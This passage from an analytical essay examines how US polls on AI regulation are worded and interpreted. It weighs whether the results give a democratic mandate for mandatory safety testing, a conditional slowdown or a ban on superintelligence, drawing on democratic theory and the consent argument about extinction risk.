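Quinnipiac asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. The other two questions offered a choice between approaches. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), the cautious option was to build AI slowly and correctly from the start, even if breakthroughs came later. In Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), it was to take a careful approach to manage potential risks to the country.

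These majorities are large enough to show that most people still choose caution when a question briefly mentions a drawback. But both choice questions were worded in favour of caution. The Axios Harris question described going slowly as certain to work, which nobody can guarantee, and paired speed with "mistakes". The Fox News option didn't mention that a careful approach might let China overtake the United States, so voters could choose it while assuming that America would stay ahead.

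None of the three questions specified how much people would have to give up. "Slower development" could mean a chatbot that arrives a month late or a cancer treatment that arrives ten years late. To someone who dislikes AI, slower development may not be a loss. A harder test would describe losses that people would notice, such as lower growth in wages and pensions.

China is the drawback that opponents of a slowdown mention most. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that President Donald Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. The Quinnipiac poll gives this argument some support, since 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China. But 86 percent supported the safety standards, so at least 55 percent of Americans must have held both views:

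86 + 69 − 100 = 55 percent

Claims Journal points out that the poll doesn't show how people rank the two aims. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China. People rated each aim separately, so the survey doesn't show what they would choose if the aims conflicted. Most also rated economic growth as highly important, which is a reason to expect support for caution to fall if caution weakened the economy.

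### How campaigners and critics use the figures

Campaigners at the AI Policy Institute argue that a majority already supports mandatory rules. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered, and that "no regulation" always lost. This is better evidence than a question about a single policy, because people who tend to agree with any proposal have to choose between competing ones.

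The result still depends on the alternatives, which the campaigners chose. A policy that beats several unpopular ones may have drawbacks that voters would reject. The institute also presents party differences as negligible. Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC survey did rate keeping AI under human control about equally, but the parties differ on how much to regulate. In the Annenberg survey, 77 percent of Democrats but only 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little. The majority among Republicans is small enough that a change of message from the party's leaders could remove it.

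Another campaign poll shows how a questionnaire can help its sponsor. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) includes a question on whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, with no mention of cost. The question listed just before it is whether AI could be used in dangerous ways, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons", and 63 percent said yes. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had just been thinking about weapons of mass destruction when they reached the question about proving safety.

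Critics of regulation also use evidence selectively. ITIF, the think tank that accused Blue Rose Research of propaganda, highlighted a result showing that about as many Americans were optimistic as pessimistic about AI's future development. The result fairly corrects claims that almost everyone dreads AI, but it is poor evidence against regulation because optimists often want more of it. In the Annenberg survey, 43 percent of people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive thought the government had done too little, as did 57 percent of those who expected equal amounts of good and bad.

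ITIF's complaint about false choices is more useful. The Fox News question made voters choose between caution and staying ahead of China, although some people think safer systems would help American companies compete. Campaigners who accept the complaint when a question favours the industry should also accept it when a question favours caution.

### What could authorise a policy

Some democratic theorists would accept lasting poll majorities as enough reason for a government to act. The political scientist Robert Dahl considered a government's continuing responsiveness to its citizens' preferences a key characteristic of democracy. The pollster George Gallup argued that polls could tell governments what people wanted between elections. Polls can also measure opinion on a single issue, which elections can't do because voters have to judge a candidate on every issue at once.

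Gallup's point applies well to AI in 2026. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 percent of Americans trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas, AI regulation had the largest share answering "about the same", at 24 percent. Many voters who wanted stricter rules therefore had no obvious party to vote for. But a poll is a flawed substitute for an election, because respondents bear no responsibility for the outcome and the pollster decides what they can choose.

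James Fishkin objects that most poll answers aren't worth following. In *When the People Speak* (2009), he builds on the idea of rational ignorance, which is that people have little reason to study policy because one opinion among millions has almost no effect. In a deliberative poll, each person is one of a few hundred and speaks in a group small enough for the others to listen. Fishkin thinks governments should give weight to such a group's conclusions because they represent what the whole public would think under the same conditions. By this standard, nobody yet knows whether the public supports a slowdown or a ban to prevent extinction, since no deliberative poll appears to have addressed the subject.

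The philosopher Cristina Lafont replies, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), that a mini-public can't decide on behalf of people who took no part in it. Its members begin as a sample of the public, but the more they learn and change their minds, the less their views resemble everyone else's. Other citizens would have to obey conclusions they haven't reached themselves, and they can't know which side they would have taken. A South Korean who opposed the two reactors, for example, might have changed sides after a month of study or joined the outvoted minority with better arguments.

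Lafont would keep mini-publics but use them to improve the wider debate, for example by showing that public opinion is badly informed or that a government is ignoring an important objection. Fishkin could answer that millions of people will never spend a weekend studying a technical subject, so waiting for the whole public to deliberate means relying on its unprepared opinions. This is a serious problem for Lafont's approach if AI develops quickly. But her argument still shows why a deliberative poll in favour of a ban would be a reason to hold a national debate rather than a replacement for one.

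Christopher Achen defended the stability of people's attitudes in 1975, but he is much less hopeful about elections. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), he and Larry Bartels argue that most people vote according to their social identities and party loyalties, and often adopt their party's policies afterwards. They also argue that voters reward or punish governments for recent economic conditions and even for events no government controls. One of their examples is that shark attacks cost Woodrow Wilson votes in New Jersey in 1916, but Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined it and found little sign of such an effect. The broader argument rests on much more evidence, including surveys in which voters adopted their party's positions over time.

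If Achen and Bartels are right, few election results authorise any particular policy, and the standard for a mandate on AI shouldn't be higher than the standard for one on taxes or health care. Their account also gives a reason to distrust bipartisan majorities on new issues. Republicans and Democrats may agree about AI mainly because their leaders have not yet taken opposing positions.

### Whether developers need the public's consent

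So far, people who want to restrict AI have had to show that the public agrees. Some people would put the burden on companies instead. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". Requiring public buy-in implies that companies need the public's permission to take the risk.

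The argument starts from the common ethical view that it is usually wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent, even if nobody is hurt in the end. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate, and a refusal counts even if the patient has misunderstood the statistics. If superintelligence could kill everyone, its developers are exposing everyone to that risk. People can therefore object without first showing that they understand AI. On this view, a shallow or badly informed worry can't give governments a mandate for a ban, but it does show that the public hasn't agreed to the risk.

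The polls offer little sign that Americans consent to the risk. Nearly three-quarters are at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival from AI, and 74 percent told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had not much trust, or none, in the leaders of AI companies. People with so little trust in those leaders would be unlikely to agree to let them take that risk.

However, the comparison with surgery fails when one decision affects everybody. If everyone had a veto, one objector could block any airport or power station. Stopping AI also has downsides for people who haven't agreed to it. Annenberg found that 57 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research. Someone with an incurable disease might accept a small risk of catastrophe for a better chance of treatment, and a halt would take away that choice.

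An example shows how much depends on the size of the risk. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would cost a million lives, because new treatments would arrive later. With 8 billion people in the world, the delay would save more lives than it cost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than:

1 million / 8 billion = 1 in 8,000

The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it removed about a thirtieth of that risk. In one survey, the public's median answer was 1 in 30 million. If that were the chance, no delay could be worthwhile on these assumptions. The calculation leaves out the interests of future generations, which would strengthen the case for delay, and the possibility that another country would build the same system anyway,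 which would weaken it.

Supporters of the consent argument can reply that it concerns people's rights, not the number of lives saved. A company may not run a dangerous experiment on its neighbours just because the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. This is a good reason to make developers show that the risk is acceptable before they proceed. But unanimous consent is impossible, so somebody has to decide on behalf of everyone, which brings back the question of what authorises them. The consent argument therefore can't show that the public has chosen a particular restriction.

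### Verdicts on three policies

**Mandatory safety testing** has the strongest claim to a mandate. Independent standards had the support of 86 percent of respondents, even if they slowed development, and supporters outnumbered opponents by 77 points. If 77 of every 100 respondents had backed the policy without any real opinion, the remaining supporters would still equal the opponents. Majorities in both parties think the government has regulated too little, people in the conjoint experiment preferred safety to innovation, and participants in deliberative polls on everyday AI kept or strengthened their demand for safeguards. Testing is also fairly cheap and easy to reverse if it proves useless.

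A government that passed such a law through its legislature could reasonably claim public backing, but not that voters had approved a particular test, threshold or agency. The 63 percent who doubted the federal government's competence might object to some versions. Respondents also backed "requiring" companies to meet standards, which is a different policy from a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, the day before Quinnipiac published its results, Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would voluntarily accept third-party safety assessments. Respondents had answered before the announcement, so the poll doesn't measure what they thought of it.

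**A conditional slowdown**, in which companies delay more powerful systems until they pass safety evaluations, has majority support as a general direction. Slowing down or stopping had 77 percent support, and the view that AI is moving too fast was equally common seven months earlier. In the 2023 polls on a pause, supporters also outnumbered opponents, but they were not always a majority.

But the polls that show support for a slowdown don't specify how long it would last, what would end it or whether it would apply if Chinese companies carried on. At least 46 percent of Americans wanted to slow down or stop and also thought it important to stay ahead of China (77 + 69 − 100). A slowdown by both countries would satisfy them, but many might withdraw their support if only the United States slowed down. The evidence therefore supports negotiating a joint slowdown and preparing to check compliance,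 but it doesn't show that the public has accepted the consequences of slowing down alone. A split-ballot experiment that varied the length of the delay, the economic loss and China's response would help settle this, as would an election in which a candidate campaigned on a specific plan.

**A ban on superintelligence** has no mandate yet. In the survey by Bryson Gillette, about 64 percent of Americans thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once it was confirmed safe and controllable. That figure combines support for a permanent ban with support for a temporary one, and many who chose the temporary ban presumably want the technology eventually. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 30 percent preferred to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The AIMS results show some support for bans in 2023, but people who distrusted the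 government were less likely to support them.

A ban would probably also need an international agreement to work. In the conjoint experiment, Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, and Chinese participants preferred national regulation. These answers concerned other uses of AI, and people might feel differently about a technology that could kill everyone. No pollster or mini-public appears to have given people that choice for such a technology, along with the costs and the arguments on both sides.

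The lack of a mandate for a ban doesn't mean that companies have permission to build superintelligence. No more than 23 percent of Americans chose an option that didn't involve slowing or stopping development, and the case for making developers prove that their systems are safe doesn't depend on majority support for a ban. A prohibition that ended when developers met a published safety standard would fit the available polls better than a permanent one, but, as with a slowdown, pollsters would need to test whether people still supported it after considering its drawbacks.
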